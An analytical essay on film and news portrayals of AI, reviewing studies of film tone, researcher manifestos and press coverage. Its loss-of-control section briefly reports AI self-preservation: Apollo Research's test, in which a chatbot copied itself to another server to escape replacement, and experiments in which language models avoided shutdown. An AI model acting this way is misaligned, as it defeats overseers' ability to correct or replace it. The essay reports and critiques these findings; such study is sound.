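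An interpretation based on labour politics fits the earliest films best. In *Metropolis*, the master of a city has an inventor give a robot the face of Maria, whom the workers trust, so that it can mislead them. The robot is a weapon in an industrial dispute, like the armed robots in *R.U.R.* Later films moved the work into the home. The worry in *M3GAN* is still about work, but no longer about unemployment. A toy looks after a grieving child so that a busy adult doesn't have to, and Boyd sees the real nightmare as handing the child's attachment over to a product.

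Another explanation is that genre films need villains. Noessel points out that a machine is an easy one, because an audience can hate it without condemning any nation or ideology. Murphy compares many of the AI films of the 1950s to 1970s to B-movie "creature features", the low-budget monster films in which something almost human attacks people. These are good reasons for hostile machines to be common in every decade, but they can't explain a change by themselves, since the need for a villain was as strong in 1957 as in 2017. They fit Stat Significant's finding of aCONSTANT half much better than Noessel's finding of a rise.

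The kind of film that studios paid for did change. Stat Significant ranked AI films by how often other Wikipedia pages link to them and found two main groups at the top: the science fiction that followed *Star Wars* in the 1970s and 1980s, and recent franchise films. According to the article, *Star Wars* proved that the genre could make money, and studios later competed with streaming by making expensive spectacles, for which superpowered robots are ideal. These two changes coincide with the two rises in the number of AI films.

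Marvel's superhero series is the clearest case. *The Nexus of Science Fiction, Box Office Success and Technology Representation* (2026), a content analysis of the films, recorded AI 15 times and robotics eight times, and listed AI with physics and engineering among the dominant subjects. A hero's talking computer tends to return in the sequels, which would increase the number of machines on screen even if no writer had changed their mind about AI. It would also increase the number of both friendly and hostile machines, as in *Age of Ultron*, where the hero's computer assistant opposes the machine he built to keep the peace.

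The mood of science fiction as a whole may also affect how films portray machines. The Pudding's *who killed the world?* (2024), which analyses the top 200 science fiction films and series of each decade since the 1950s, describes the typical 1950s plot as one in which people face a mysterious threat, study it with science and technology, and overcome it. Robby would have fitted such stories whatever their writers thought of robots. To find out whether later films turned against machines or simply became gloomier, someone would have to score films about aliens, epidemics and space travel on the same scale as films about AI. If those other films became gloomier to the same degree after the 1950s, the change had little to do with AI.

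## Do the stories show the dangers that researchers describe?

A film full of hostile machines may show none of the dangers that researchers worry about, while a film that gets everything else about computers wrong may show one of them accurately. Checking this means comparing the plots with a list of real dangers, and researchers don't agree on the list. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, divide the debate about AI risk into three groups. One fears a catastrophe caused by extremely capable machines, another sees AI as a force to unleash, and a third concentrates on the harm that AI does already. The third group may see a story that fits the first group's fears as a distraction.

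### Films and manifestos

Chris Noessel made the most direct comparison. His scores for the tone of films were a by-product of a larger project to identify the stories that film-makers should tell about AI but don't. For each film or series, he considered what it implied people should do about AI now. He called these implications "takeaways". Sci-fi Interfaces lists 35, and one work could have several.

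Noessel then collected nine manifestos, his term for documents and books that recommend what to do about AI, and condensed them into one list of imperatives. He linked each takeaway to any related imperatives. For example, he linked "AI will seek to subjugate us" to the imperatives that AI must not do what people don't want it to do and that its goals must match ours. The items left without links were the imperatives that films omit and the takeaways that they invent. Sci-fi Interfaces calls the condensing of the manifestos "not scientific" and open to debate.

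Films covered 22 of the imperatives and omitted 27. Noessel sorted them into five groups, shown here with some examples:

| Group | Found on screen | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Build the right AI | Goals that match ours, a way to switch it off, freedom from bias | Understandable reasons for decisions, a right to human review |
| Build it in the right way | Study of how people respond to AI | Cooperation among researchers, a wider range of people involved |
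| Manage the risks | Privacy laws, a ban on autonomous weapons | Help for workers, fair sharing of benefits, liability law |
| Monitor AI | A watch for malicious AI | Ways to measure when AI is becoming dangerous |
| Inform the public accurately | None | Avoiding hype, teaching legislators about AI |

The figure of 22 out of 49 doesn't measure how accurately the stories show danger, because some of the missing imperatives, such as funding AI research, don't describe a danger. Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Sci-fi Interfaces lists reliability as missing on the grounds that every AI on screen is reliable, but the survey includes *2001*, in which HAL reports a fault that doesn't exist. It also lists as missing the idea of building superintelligent AIs that keep each other in check, although "Multiple AIs balance" is one of the 35 takeaways. A second coder could easily have reached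 a different total.

Noessel ranked the takeaways from the films in his survey by frequency. "AI will be useful servants" came first, "Evil will use AI for Evil" second and "AI will seek to subjugate us" third, so the films showed people misusing AI more often than they showed AI trying to rule. Attempts to eliminate humanity ranked fourteenth.

The mechanisms that risk researchers describe ranked lower still. An AI that pursues its goal by unreasonable means was 23rd, one that resists changes to a damaging goal was 25th, and one that interprets instructions in surprising ways was 26th. So films often show a machine seizing power, but seldom in the way researchers think it might happen. Noessel complains that the AI in such films is often bad "for no reason or a silly reason".

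About a third of the takeaways matched nothing in the manifestos. These include the ideas that AI is evil by nature, wants to become human or can suddenly become conscious, as the computer in *Electric Dreams* (1984) does after someone spills champagne on it. The most misleading, according to Sci-fi Interfaces, is the idea that AI will learn to value life just by observing how lovable people are, because researchers expect that its makers will have to build this in. When Noessel later gave awards to the most scientific films, he added one point for each takeaway that matched an imperative and subtracted five for each distracting myth, according to *Untold AI video*.

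He also put stories about AI citizens among the inventions, because in 2018 he thought machines with general intelligence were a long way off, and this part of his list has dated fastest. Most of the manifestos came from people and organisations concerned with very powerful future AI, including the Future of Life Institute and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Manifestos by critics of present-day AI would probably have revealed different gaps.

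### Characters and hiring software

Isabella Hermann, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, begins *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) by saying that the real risks are that governments and companies will use AI to score, nudge, exploit and watch people and to discriminate against them. She thinks science fiction hides these risks from anyone who takes it literally.

Hermann argues that the stories are meant to tell human dramas to a human audience. Drama needs characters who want something, so writers give machines a will or a humanlike mind regardless of what the technology can do. Viewers who treat these characters as forecasts will look for danger in the machines' intentions and overlook the people who build and run them. But real machines have no intentions, she argues, and they serve the interests of those people.

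In *Ex Machina*, for example, the audience has to understand that Ava is a robot and then stop thinking about it, so an actress plays her, with visual effects to make her look mechanical. Viewers can then argue about whether she is conscious. Hermann is more worried about unseen software that others use to manipulate people for political or commercial ends. Her example is a recruiting tool at Amazon that learned from past data to favor men. It would be hard to make a thriller about that tool because it has no human form and doesn't try to escape.

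Hermann wants audiences to read the machines as metaphors, and doesn't ask film-makers to be more realistic. HAL, for example, can stand for an organisation that won't admit its faults and blames "human error", and robots who demand their freedom can stand for people without equal rights. She objects to demanding rights for actual robots while poorly paid workers label data and sift violent material for technology companies. Walton (2024), in *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction*, puts a similar objection more harshly, by imagining people who live near daily massacres and discover a genre of stories in which they are expected to empathise with the murderers' weapons.

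Hermann explains convincingly why writers make AI humanlike, but much of her argument depends on a less convincing claim, that machines have no intentions. One of her examples is AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 and could do nothing else. Developers have since built systems that plan and carry out long tasks, and in experiments by Tice and colleagues, language models sometimes chose to avoid shutdown. People are still responsible for such systems, but a system can behave dangerously even when this serves nobody's interests.

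Films also hide companies less than the argument suggests. Cave, Dihal and colleagues (*Who Makes AI?*, 2023) found 86 influential films that show or mention the makers of an AI. In 32 of these (37%) the AI is a company's product, and in ten it comes from the military. Poerio (*The Evil Corporation Trope*, 2022) analysed seven films in which companies misuse science or technology, including *WALL-E*. Poerio chose the films because they fit this description, so they show that popular films can blame a company, but not how common such films are.

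Films seldom show the everyday harm on Hermann's list. "AI will make privacy impossible" ranked 22nd among Noessel's takeaways. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports a similar impression among 25 scholars interviewed in 2020. They thought that the best-known stories presented AI either as a threat or as a cure for everything, and they saw a lack of stories about social justice and about ordinary uses such as cleaning and care for the elderly. Chubb, Reed and Cowling acknowledge that these were opinions, and they did not count stories. Noessel's count partly contradicts the scholars, since AI as a useful servant was the most common takeaway, although viewers learn little from a servant like C-3PO about ordinary uses such as the software in a care home.

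### The man in the laboratory

Cave and colleagues mainly studied the characters who build AI in films. They started with 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020, chosen for their revenue or prizes, and found 142 that feature AI. Of these, 86 show the AI's makers, 116 in total. Nine of the makers (8%) were female, compared with 22% of people who work in AI.

The count is unusual because its "makers" include companies, robots, aliens and animals. The nine female makers are seven women, an alien in a *Transformers* film and a company run by an emoji. Counting only individual humans hardly changes the result, since that leaves 88 men and seven women, so women make up 7%. The earliest of the seven is Frau Farbissina in *Austin Powers* (1997).

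Films also have a standard explanation for why someone builds an AI. In 19 films, a male creator makes a humanlike AI for personal reasons, usually to replace someone he has lost, have an ideal lover or copy himself. Of the 116 makers, 38 are geniuses, and 37 of those are male. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan works alone in a house that visitors can reach only by helicopter.

Stories in which the danger begins with one brilliant man's grief or vanity suggest that the obvious remedy is a better man. The manifestos recommend more cooperation between researchers and the involvement of a wider range of people, and Noessel found neither on screen. He attributes this to the medium, because development work is slow and repetitive and films compress it into a montage. A lone genius also makes it easier to assign blame. Most of these films seem closer to the view of Gall in *R.U.R.*, who blamed his own tinkering,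 than to that of Alquist, who blamed the owners.

### Loss of control

The objections so far concern how films portray AI. They don't rebut the oldest fear in these stories, loss of control, which is that people will no longer be able to direct or stop powerful AI systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell asks how people can keep machines far more powerful than themselves from ever having power over them. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* points out that science fiction writers have asked this from the start.

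*R.U.R.*, *Colossus* and Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" all assume that machines become more capable than people and do things people don't want. Neither assumption requires the machine to hate anyone or to be conscious. Colossus is trying to keep the peace, as its makers intended. AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment?* explains misalignment with older tales, such as King Midas and some golem stories, in which someone gets exactly what they asked for and discovers too late that it isn't what they meant. Hermann's point that drama demands humanlike characters doesn't undermine the parallel with misalignment, because these plots would work just as well with a machine that had no personality.

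Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, gives a reason to expect such a machine to resist its owners. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he says that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will try to survive, even if nobody told it to, because it will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

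The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that this is an old assumption about intelligence, and that people don't behave this way. Someone who goes to fetch you a cup of coffee doesn't first gather all the world's resources and make sure that nobody can stop them. The example shows that intelligence doesn't always lead to a struggle for survival and power, but it doesn't rule out that it sometimes does. The person fetching the coffee also cares about many other things, and the two sides disagree about whether an AI would.

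The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has a different objection. He thinks a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body that it constantly had to maintain. Survival would then be its most basic goal, and the machine would probably refuse a lot of work.

Quanta Magazine also checked one of the stories Hinton tells, about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to escape replacement. The magazine traced it to a test by Apollo Research, in which researchers told the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and said that nothing else mattered. The test is therefore poor evidence that chatbots want to live. Hinton said he had relied on a different document, from the AI company Anthropic. The essay concludes that there is no reason to fear an AI that tricks or destroys people to avoid shutdown, "unless, of course, we tell them to". That is a large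 exception, since anyone with access to such a system can give it a reckless instruction. Mitchell herself says AI with access to your bank account could do catastrophic damage "even if they're just role-playing".

Some people who take AI risk seriously dislike the comparison with films. The journalist Kelsey Piper has said that the cigarette company Philip Morris is a better comparison than the Terminator. *Followup on Terminator*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against Piper's comparison when the threat is to humanity's existence. The comparison suits the harms on Hermann's list, because a cigarette company profits from a product that injures people. But governments can tax a cigarette company, sue it or close it down, and nobody could do this to an AI that was out of human control. In this respect the Terminator films are closer to the danger, even though they are wrong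 about killer robots.

### Is a film plot evidence?

People on both sides of this debate appeal to films. World Literature Today quotes a film-maker who is alarmed that nobody seems to remember Skynet. On the other side, Teresa Heffernan's *Orga is not Mecha* (2023) traces the AI industry's warnings about superintelligent machines to fiction. Heffernan calls the anxiety irrational and thinks it takes the place of something harder to face, the industry's responsibility for damage to society and the environment.

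Probability theory gives a simple test of whether a film should change anyone's mind:

odds after the film = odds before × (chance of such a film if the danger is real / chance of such a film if it isn't)

Suppose someone puts the odds that AI will escape human control at 1 to 9. If studios would be just as likely to make films about robot revolts in a world where AI could never escape control, the films are no reason to change those odds. This is roughly true, because audiences would enjoy conflict and studios would repeat their successes however safe AI was.

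A danger's resemblance to Skynet in *The Terminator* therefore doesn't justify the film-maker's alarm or a sceptic's dismissal. Heffernan may be right about where the fear came from, but a belief from a bad source can still be correct. An argument made within a story, however, can be judged on its merits. Samuel Butler's case for a gradual takeover by useful machines, for example, is as strong in his novel as in his letter to a newspaper.

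Stories can still be useful for thinking about the future. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin surveys tools for this purpose, mostly from the humanities, and says that none can reliably predict what AI will do. But the tools can widen the range of futures people consider, which makes surprises less likely.

If fiction had frightened computer scientists, their papers might show it. In *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* (2019), Mubin, Wadibhasme and colleagues searched a large digital library of computing research for 18 famous fictional robots. They found 121 relevant mentions in 102 publications from 1973 to 2017. Most mentions were neutral or utopian, and the team thought researchers made too little use of fiction's darker side.

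This result is weak evidence against the idea that computer scientists took their fears from films. A search for robots by name misses any paper that discusses a robot uprising without naming a particular robot. Scientists can also absorb a fear from a film without citing it. And people who warn about human extinction often publish in books and philosophy journals instead.

### Fights that people can win

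Fiction can also make a danger look smaller than it is, because people may underestimate a disaster that would make a dull plot. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the term "good-story bias" for this. Bostrom asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successors. He thought that such an extinction might be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes manage to repel, but "it wouldn't be much fun to watch". LessWrong's *Good-Story Bias* explains the bias as a preference for predictions that sound good as stories, although sounding good doesn't make a prediction more likely to come true.

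An AI far cleverer than people is hard to write into a film because it could outthink the heroes at every step. Sci-fi Interfaces describes the usual solution, which is to make the machine weaker. Skynet isn't very clever, and other machines are so new that they still have faults people can exploit. This gives the heroes a chance, and in Boyd's count they win in four-fifths of the films with a dangerous AI. That share isn't evidence of the real odds, so someone who learned about AI only from films could overestimate both the chance of a war with machines and the chance of winning it.

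Bostrom's paper also describes a catastrophe he calls an "evolutionary whimper". Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than people do. Minds that spent all their resources on productive work would outcompete any that spent some on play or other "hobbies". Over time, the things people value might disappear, possibly including consciousness. The scenario requires no hostile machines and has no moment when a hero could step in.

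The recruiting tool that preferred men is a far smaller danger than this one, and Hermann and Bostrom have very different priorities. But both dangers are hard to film because neither has a villain.

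## Was the press hostile to AI before ChatGPT?

Most researchers who analyzed news stories about AI from before ChatGPT found more hope than fear. Several also found that worry was growing, especially after 2015. Critics who say reporters trust the technology industry too much and critics who say reporters have turned against it can therefore both cite studies of the same years, and sometimes the same study.

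### Giant brains

Popular writing about thinking machines is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In 1949 Edmund Berkeley published *Giant Brains: Or Machines That Think*, which was, according to Communications of the ACM, the first book on electronic computers for a broad audience. Berkeley discussed self-steering lawnmowers, automatic translation and machines that take dictation. He devoted one chapter to what such machines might do for people and another to how society might control them. Later writers on the coming computer revolution also tended to express both hope and worry.

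The phrase "giant brains" stayed in use longer than the machines that Berkeley described. *Behind the Giant Brains* (1957), in Radio & Television News, featured the IBM 650, a computer that businesses bought for accounting and bookkeeping.

Penn State describes one of the period's office cartoons, in which an angry boss tells an employee called Morris that the company doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. Yood, a researcher whose work the university describes, suggests that the brain metaphor helped people make sense of computers but also made them anxious, because it presented the computer as a faster and more efficient thinker than they were. The makers of business machines responded with a large public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to persuade people that the electronic brain would not destroy jobs.

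None of this evidence is quantitative, and cartoons aren't news reports. But it shows that fear needn't come from hostile writing. People worried about the electronic brain because writers had exaggerated what it could do, so articles that praised the machine could also frighten readers.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Many later studies start from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, by Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Fast and Horvitz collected every article the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They chose to study paragraphs because a single sentence may refer to AI only as "it", while coders who read a whole article too often miss the relevant passage.

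Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph for 15 cents a time. They rated how closely the paragraph related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future, each on a five-point scale. They also ticked any hopes or concerns it expressed, from better healthcare to loss of control. Fast and Horvitz averaged the ratings, dropped paragraphs that had little to do with AI and grouped the rest by article. An article counted as optimistic if its average optimism rating was above the middle of the scale, and pessimistic if below.

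Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. After 2009 the Times published far more articles about AI, both optimistic and pessimistic.

The coders were not very consistent about tone. Fast and Horvitz report 70% agreement on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic, without correcting for chance. If three-quarters of the labels were optimistic, two coders who guessed in that proportion would agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. If the 70% refers to pairs of coders, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be only (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.2. But random mistakes are unlikely to explain the result, because they would have brought the numbers of optimistic and pessimistic articles closer together. A shared habit of reading neutral news as optimistic could explain part of it.

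The ratings measure tone, but later reviews have made this less clear. Kelley and colleagues, for example, list the study under sentiment analysis. Fast and Horvitz used paid readers because, they say, traditional sentiment analysis does not capture optimism and pessimism.

Pessimism about AI can mean doubt that it will ever work, as well as alarm about what it might do. Concern that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, when the Times described an industry in retreat because it had not delivered machines that could recognise objects or reason like a person. Some of the pessimistic minority in the 1980s therefore thought AI was too weak rather than dangerous.

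### The rise in fear of losing control

One result in the same data supports the complaint that the press was alarmist. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. But this rise is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, in fewer than 3% of the paragraphs.

Because such concerns were rare, Fast and Horvitz had to decide how many of the three coders must mark a concern in a paragraph for it to count. They tested the options on another concern, military uses of AI, by checking every paragraph in which at least one coder had marked it. They compared the rules on precision, the share of paragraphs the rule accepted that expressed the concern, and recall, the share of paragraphs expressing the concern that the rule accepted.

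| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Of every 100 paragraphs that at least one coder ticked, 81 were really about military uses. Requiring two votes would have removed all 19 mistakes, but also about 33 of the 81 correct cases. Fast and Horvitz chose to accept the mistakes rather than lose those cases, so they required only one vote. The first row shows perfect recall because, as they acknowledge, they did not look for paragraphs that all three coders had missed.

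If the coders were as accurate about loss of control as about military use, they mislabeled about 44 of the 231 mentions. They may have been less accurate, because "loss of control" is a vaguer category. The study defined it with the examples of Skynet and *Ex Machina*, so coders might have counted any mention of a sinister robot.

But wrong ticks alone probably didn't produce the rise. If coders had wrongly ticked 1% of AI articles in every period, and the measured share had gone from 2% to 6%, the true share would have gone from 1% to 5%, a fivefold rise instead of a threefold one. A constant error rate makes the proportional rise look smaller, so wrong ticks could create a rise only if coders made them on a larger share of recent articles.

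Combining paragraphs into articles creates a bigger problem. An article counted as mentioning loss of control if a coder had marked at least one of its paragraphs. If each paragraph about AI has a 3% chance of being marked, an article with five such paragraphs has about a 14% chance of counting (1 − 0.97⁵). The share of articles that counted could therefore rise because the Times began to discuss AI at greater length, even if each paragraph was no more likely to mention loss of control. Fast and Horvitz don't report how many paragraphs about AI the average article had in each period.

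The articles they quote suggest that something had changed. One from 2009 reported that computer scientists were debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. That year a front-page story covered a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California, part of a study that Horvitz himself had co-chaired. An article from 2015 explained why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried about machines without morality. In these cases, the newspaper was reporting alarm raised by scientists and a businessman.

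Hopes for AI in healthcare and education became more common along with the worries. Views of its effect on work became more negative, though, with fewer articles predicting easier work and more predicting lost jobs. The keywords most typical of AI articles from 2010 to 2015 included "doomsday", but also "driverless vehicles", "start-ups" and "empathy".

Fast and Horvitz also checked whether the rise was limited to the Times. They trained a program on the labelled paragraphs to recognise talk of losing control, and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Its precision was 0.8 in a hand-checked sample of 100 posts. Talk of losing control rose on Reddit much as it had in the Times, so the trend is less likely to have come from the taste of a few editors. This doesn't show that readers got the fear from the newspaper, because people on Reddit had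 also heard from Musk and Hawking. The check also didn't cover the main finding, that optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones.

For the years before 1986, the Times offered only short abstracts. Between 1956 and 1986, 40 of these mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots. The robots of the 1950s were mostly missiles, and those of the 1960s and 1970s were mostly spacecraft. Coverage in the early 1980s included the first article expressing worry about AI and jobs, the first report of a death (a robot arm had killed a factory worker) and a robot that could prepare meals for people with paralysis. This is too little material to measure tone. The search would also have missed articles about an "electronic brain" unless they used one of the newer words, so the period when the brain metaphor was most popular is almost absent from the count.

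### Was the Times typical?

In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho wanted to look beyond a single newspaper, so they searched the New York Times, the Washington Post, USA Today, the Los Angeles Times and the New York Post for articles from January 2009 to September 2018 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". But the New York Times supplied 1,475 of the 2,211 articles, or two-thirds. (The article gives the total as 2,485, which is 274 more than the sum of its figures for the separate papers. Exactly 274 articles came from the Los Angeles Times, which the team seems to have counted twice.) Three graduate students coded a sample of 399 articles, drawn in proportion to the number from each paper, so the New York Times dominated the sample as well.

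According to the team, 53% of the articles mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 48% at least one risk. Their more detailed table makes the two almost equal:

| What the article mentions | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | 96 | 24% |
| Risks only | 89 | 22% |
| Both | 99 | 25% |
| Neither | 115 | 29% |

By these figures, only seven more articles mentioned a benefit (195) than a risk (188). Chuan and colleagues conclude that reporters discussed benefits more often than risks. The difference is clearer when each type of benefit and risk is counted separately, since one article can mention several.

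Only 34 articles (9%) were mainly about a threat from AI, and half of those also mentioned benefits. Fifteen were mainly about science fiction. The most common risks were that the technology doesn't work well enough, takes jobs and invades privacy. The coders also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk or benefit. Reporters were fairly specific about jobs, privacy and misuse, but vague about threats to human existence and AI that runs out of control.

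Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether press coverage of AI was negative. They had noticed that people often blamed public concern about AI on negative coverage illustrated with pictures from *The Terminator*. They called this belief "Terminator Syndrome" because it could end a conversation between scientists and the public before it began. They used Google's sentiment software to analyze news from 1956 to 2018 and found no evidence that coverage was negative.

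*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) explains that the study's sixty-two-year series came from the New York Times alone. A broader collection of outlets covered just three months of 2017 and 2018. Sentiment software can also score grim words as a grim view of AI, as with the cancer headline in the first section. The study shows that the language of AI news wasn't especially dark, but not that the press was favourable to AI.

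For a corpus that isn't mostly the Times, the best source is Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*. These researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American sources between 2012 and 2020. They found 125,567 that mentioned AI, and looked in these for phrases typical of four frames:

| Frame | What it predicts or describes | Times found |
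|---|---|---|
| AI Competition | A race between countries or companies | 1,702 |
| World Without Work | AI replaces human labour | 688 |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI creates enormous wealth | 670 |
| Killer Robots | Weapons that choose targets without supervision | 480 |

The Killer Robots frame appeared in about 0.4% of the articles. This is a minimum, because software that looks for set phrases will miss articles that express the same fear in other words. But even if the software missed nine out of ten such articles, the true share would be only about 4%. Most articles had no identifiable frame and just reported what a company was doing.

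The corpus of Imbrie and colleagues is biased in the opposite direction from a newspaper archive, because it includes press releases, in which companies seldom describe their own products as dangerous. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 924 of the 3,540 uses of a frame, or 26%.

In the same data, the New York Times accounts for 121 of the 480 uses of the Killer Robots frame, a quarter of the total from 325 sources, but only seven uses of the Economic Gold Rush frame. The newspaper that researchers study most therefore seems to have been unusually interested in dangerous AI. If its coverage was still mostly optimistic, the American press as a whole was probably no more hostile than the Times.

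*From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a thesis from the University of Delaware, suggests why people remember the press as hostile to AI. In its small sample of stories from three newspapers and a cable news network, the two most common frames were social progress and runaway science, the category for Frankenstein's monster. Most of the stories were positive about AI, so a reader could easily have seen a runaway-science story every few weeks while reading mainly good news.

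### The case that reporters were too trusting

Everyday coverage of AI was more about business than about jobs, weapons or doomsday. In Chuan and colleagues' sample, business and the economy were the main subject of more than a third of articles and came up in two-thirds. Of the 143 articles mainly about business, 51 mentioned only benefits and 15 only risks. People from companies were the most common sources, appearing in 65% of all articles, while scientists appeared in 29%. Scientists had been more prominent between 2009 and 2012, before AI became a large industry.

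*An Industry-Led Debate*, a Reuters Institute study by Brennen and Nielsen, found the same pattern in eight months of reporting on AI by six mainstream outlets in Britain. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), nearly 60% of articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, ranging from running shoes to sex robots. Industry also supplied more sources than any other group, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers.

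Brennen and Nielsen object more to what this coverage left out than to its cheerful tone. Reporters presented AI as a competent solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether something else would work better. They treated AI mainly as a matter for private companies, which left little room for the idea that the public might have a say.

Coverage of medical AI was even more favourable. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications* found that most articles about AI in screening and diagnosis emphasised social progress or economic development, and that very few discussed the technology's ethical, legal and social implications. A mistake in screening or diagnosis could kill a patient, so a sceptical reporter would have had plenty to ask.

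The newsletter AI Snake Oil gives examples of such trust. Its writers examined more than 50 articles from major publications and listed 18 recurring ways in which the articles misled readers. They found 19 problems in a single December 2019 New York Times article about educational technology. Because they were looking for misleading articles, their collection shows how hype works but not how common it was.

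This evidence shows clearly whom reporters listened to, but less clearly that they were wrong to listen. Companies were building most of the new systems, and a report on a product has to mention the company that makes it. An executive's forecast that AI would soon transform an industry may have sounded like hype in 2018 but seem less so now. The stronger criticism is that few articles included anyone who could have disputed the forecast.

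### The case that they were turning critical

By contrast, Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, concluded that coverage had become more critical over time, both in its language and in how often it mentioned risks. They studied 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the Guardian, the New York Times and the technology outlets Wired and Gizmodo.

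Their selection rule was stricter than that of Chuan and colleagues. An article had to mention AI at least twice in the text, or once in the title or description. Only 454 New York Times articles qualified, whereas Chuan and colleagues found 1,475 over a shorter period. The databases may differ, but many of the 1,475 probably mentioned AI just once. Articles about AI have more room for criticism than articles that mention it in passing, so a stricter rule may make the press look more critical.

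Nguyen and Hekman looked for four risks by searching for words associated with them, such as "discrimination" for biased data and "privacy" for surveillance. Their chart gives figures as high as 56%, but these seem to be shares of the articles that mentioned at least one risk. The shares of the whole corpus are much lower:

| Risk | Articles | Share in the chart | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
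| Biased data | 931 | 56% | 30% |
| Surveillance | 756 | 45% | 24% |
| Cybercrime and cyberwar | 621 | 37% | 20% |
| False information | 279 | 17% | 9% |

Loss of control is not among the four. The criticism that grew in this count was of things companies and governments were already doing with AI, such as using software that treats ethnic minorities unfairly. Articles about regulating AI rose from two in 2012 to 84 in 2019. A press officer might well have found such coverage hostile, but it had little to do with killer robots like the Terminator.

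Some of the growth could come from the method, because the average article became 39% longer between 2010 and 2020, and a longer article is more likely to contain any given word. Individual reporters also had a large influence. Cade Metz wrote nearly 200 articles for Wired and the New York Times, so he may have written about one in six of the 1,148 articles those two outlets supplied. If a reporter like that moves from covering research to covering facial recognition, it could look as if journalism as a whole has changed.

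Chuan and colleagues found that the share of their articles mentioning ethics rose from 8% in 2017 (about 10 of 123) to 27% in 2018 (about 38 of 142), an increase unlikely to be due to chance. The number of negative articles also rose in 2018, but the team did not report it as a share of the total, which was also growing.

Attitudes to AI also varied with an outlet's politics. Neuroscience News describes a study of 7,840 articles from May 2019 to May 2021, in which liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative ones, apparently because they worried more that it would magnify social biases. Coverage became more negative after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, which had made people more alert to such biases. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talks about artificial intelligence may have everything to do with political ideology* (2023) lists the New York Times and the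 Washington Post among the liberal outlets, and the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post among the conservative ones. Brennen and Nielsen had already found a similar split in Britain, where left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination and privacy, and right-leaning ones emphasised economics and geopolitics.

The usual archives come mostly from liberal newspapers, so this is another reason to think they exaggerate hostility to AI. Nguyen and Hekman make a similar point about their own choice of the Times and the Guardian, which scored slightly lower for sentiment than Wired and Gizmodo.

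Studies of AI news alone can't show whether reporters had become more negative about AI in particular or about everything. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that American headlines on all subjects grew more negative between 2000 and 2019, with more anger and fear. This trend may account for part of the darker language about AI. A proper test would compare articles about AI with articles about other subjects, such as medicine or aviation, in the same newspapers and years. General negativity is a weaker explanation for the political split, because right-leaning outlets had more negative headlines overall, but left-leaning outlets were more averse to AI.

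### A count that points the other way

Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022), in *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the trend. They used software to sort 10,089 articles from the New York Times and the Washington Post, published between 1985 and 2020, into topics, and read 1,039 articles themselves to identify frames. In their account, coverage was more dystopian until the end of the 1990s and became more utopian in the new century. Over the whole period, it was more optimistic than pessimistic.

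The team included articles about automation, which brings in factories and offices where nobody spoke of AI. Their categories are also broader than the names suggest. "Frankenstein monster", the most dystopian of the ten frames, covers both threats to humankind and algorithms that take over jobs. "Shortcoming", which means that the technology doesn't work properly, also counts as dystopian. Their example is a 1989 Washington Post article about machines that could translate words but not meaning. Coverage from the early years may therefore look dystopian partly because the machines worked badly, which fits the Times's complaints in 1988 about slow progress.

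The optimistic result is also less clear than it sounds. The three most common frames were "Helping hand", in which AI assists people, "Shortcoming", and "Conflict", in which people accept the technology reluctantly. The team itself classified two of these as negative. It reported no measure of agreement between coders and no yearly figures for the frames, so it is difficult to check when or how sharply the balance changed.

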